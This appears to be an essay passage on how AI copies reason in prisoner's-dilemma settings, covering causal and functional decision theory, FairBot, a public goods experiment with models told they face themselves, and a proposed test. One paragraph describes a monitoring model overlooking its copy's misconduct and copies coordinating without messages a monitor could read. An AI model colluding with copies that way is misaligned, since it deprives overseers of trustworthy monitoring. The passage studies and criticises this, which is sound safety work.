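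The obvious objection to causal reasoning is that two copies who use it get 1 point each, while two who reason evidentially get 3. Causal theorists reply that a disposition to cooperate can be useful, and that a model able to set its policy before being copied should choose a policy of cooperating. But they hold that once the copies exist and must choose separately, each does better by defecting. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) showed that this is the same dispute as the one over Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted a person's choice.

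Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third answer in *Functional Decision Theory*. Two exact copies in the same situation are running one calculation, so each should choose as if it were deciding the result of that calculation wherever it runs. The only possible results are then 3 points each or 1 point each, so both should cooperate. This argument is persuasive for exact copies, but it is much less clear whether it applies to an Opus 5 and an Opus 5.5, because there is no agreed way to tell when two different systems are running the same calculation.

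Players who could read each other's code might not need to estimate p. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, because it is provable that they cooperate if a proof of their cooperation exists, and by Löb's theorem such a proof must then exist. This is the same theorem that stops an agent from trusting its successor. Claude models can't use the method, since they don't see each other's weights in a conversation and nobody knows how to prove much about behaviour from weights.

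Cooperation between copies isn't always desirable. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners cooperate by staying silent, which hinders the police. A model that monitors its copy could likewise "cooperate" by overlooking the copy's misconduct, which would harm the people relying on the monitor. Anthropic's rule against special leniency forbids this, however high p is.

Anthropic also measures how much its models consider only the direct causal effects of their actions when other ways of reasoning could apply. Mythos 5.1 scored similarly to earlier models. Anthropic lists this tendency among the factors that affect how reliable its safety assessment is, presumably because copies that treated their choices as linked could coordinate without sending messages that a monitor could read.

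### Telling models that they are playing themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models behave differently when they believe they are facing themselves. Four models played many rounds of a public goods game, in which each player decides how many points to put into a shared pot, and the organisers multiply the pot and divide it equally. With two players and a multiplier of 1.6, each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to each of them. The contributor loses 0.2 points if the other player's contribution stays the same, but gains 0.6 if the other player also adds a point.

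The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. Models instructed to pursue the common good tended to contribute less when told they were playing themselves, while models instructed to act selfishly tended to contribute more.

The near-copy argument predicts the second result but the opposite of the first. A model with cooperative instructions that expected its copy to match it should have contributed as much as it could. Perhaps these models weren't sure the copy had the same instructions, or perhaps the word "yourself" made them suspect a trick. The game also lasted many rounds, so a purely causal reasoner could have contributed early to encourage the other player. Contributions alone can't show which theory a model was following, if it was following one at all.

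A single round of the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would be easier to interpret. A tester could tell each model whether its opponent was a copy, a successor or a rival, and whether the opponent had the same instructions. The model would then estimate p, the probability that both would make the same choice, and choose. With enough repetitions, the tester could compare these estimates with how often the models made the same choice, and check whether a model's choice in one conversation helped predict its copy's choice in another.
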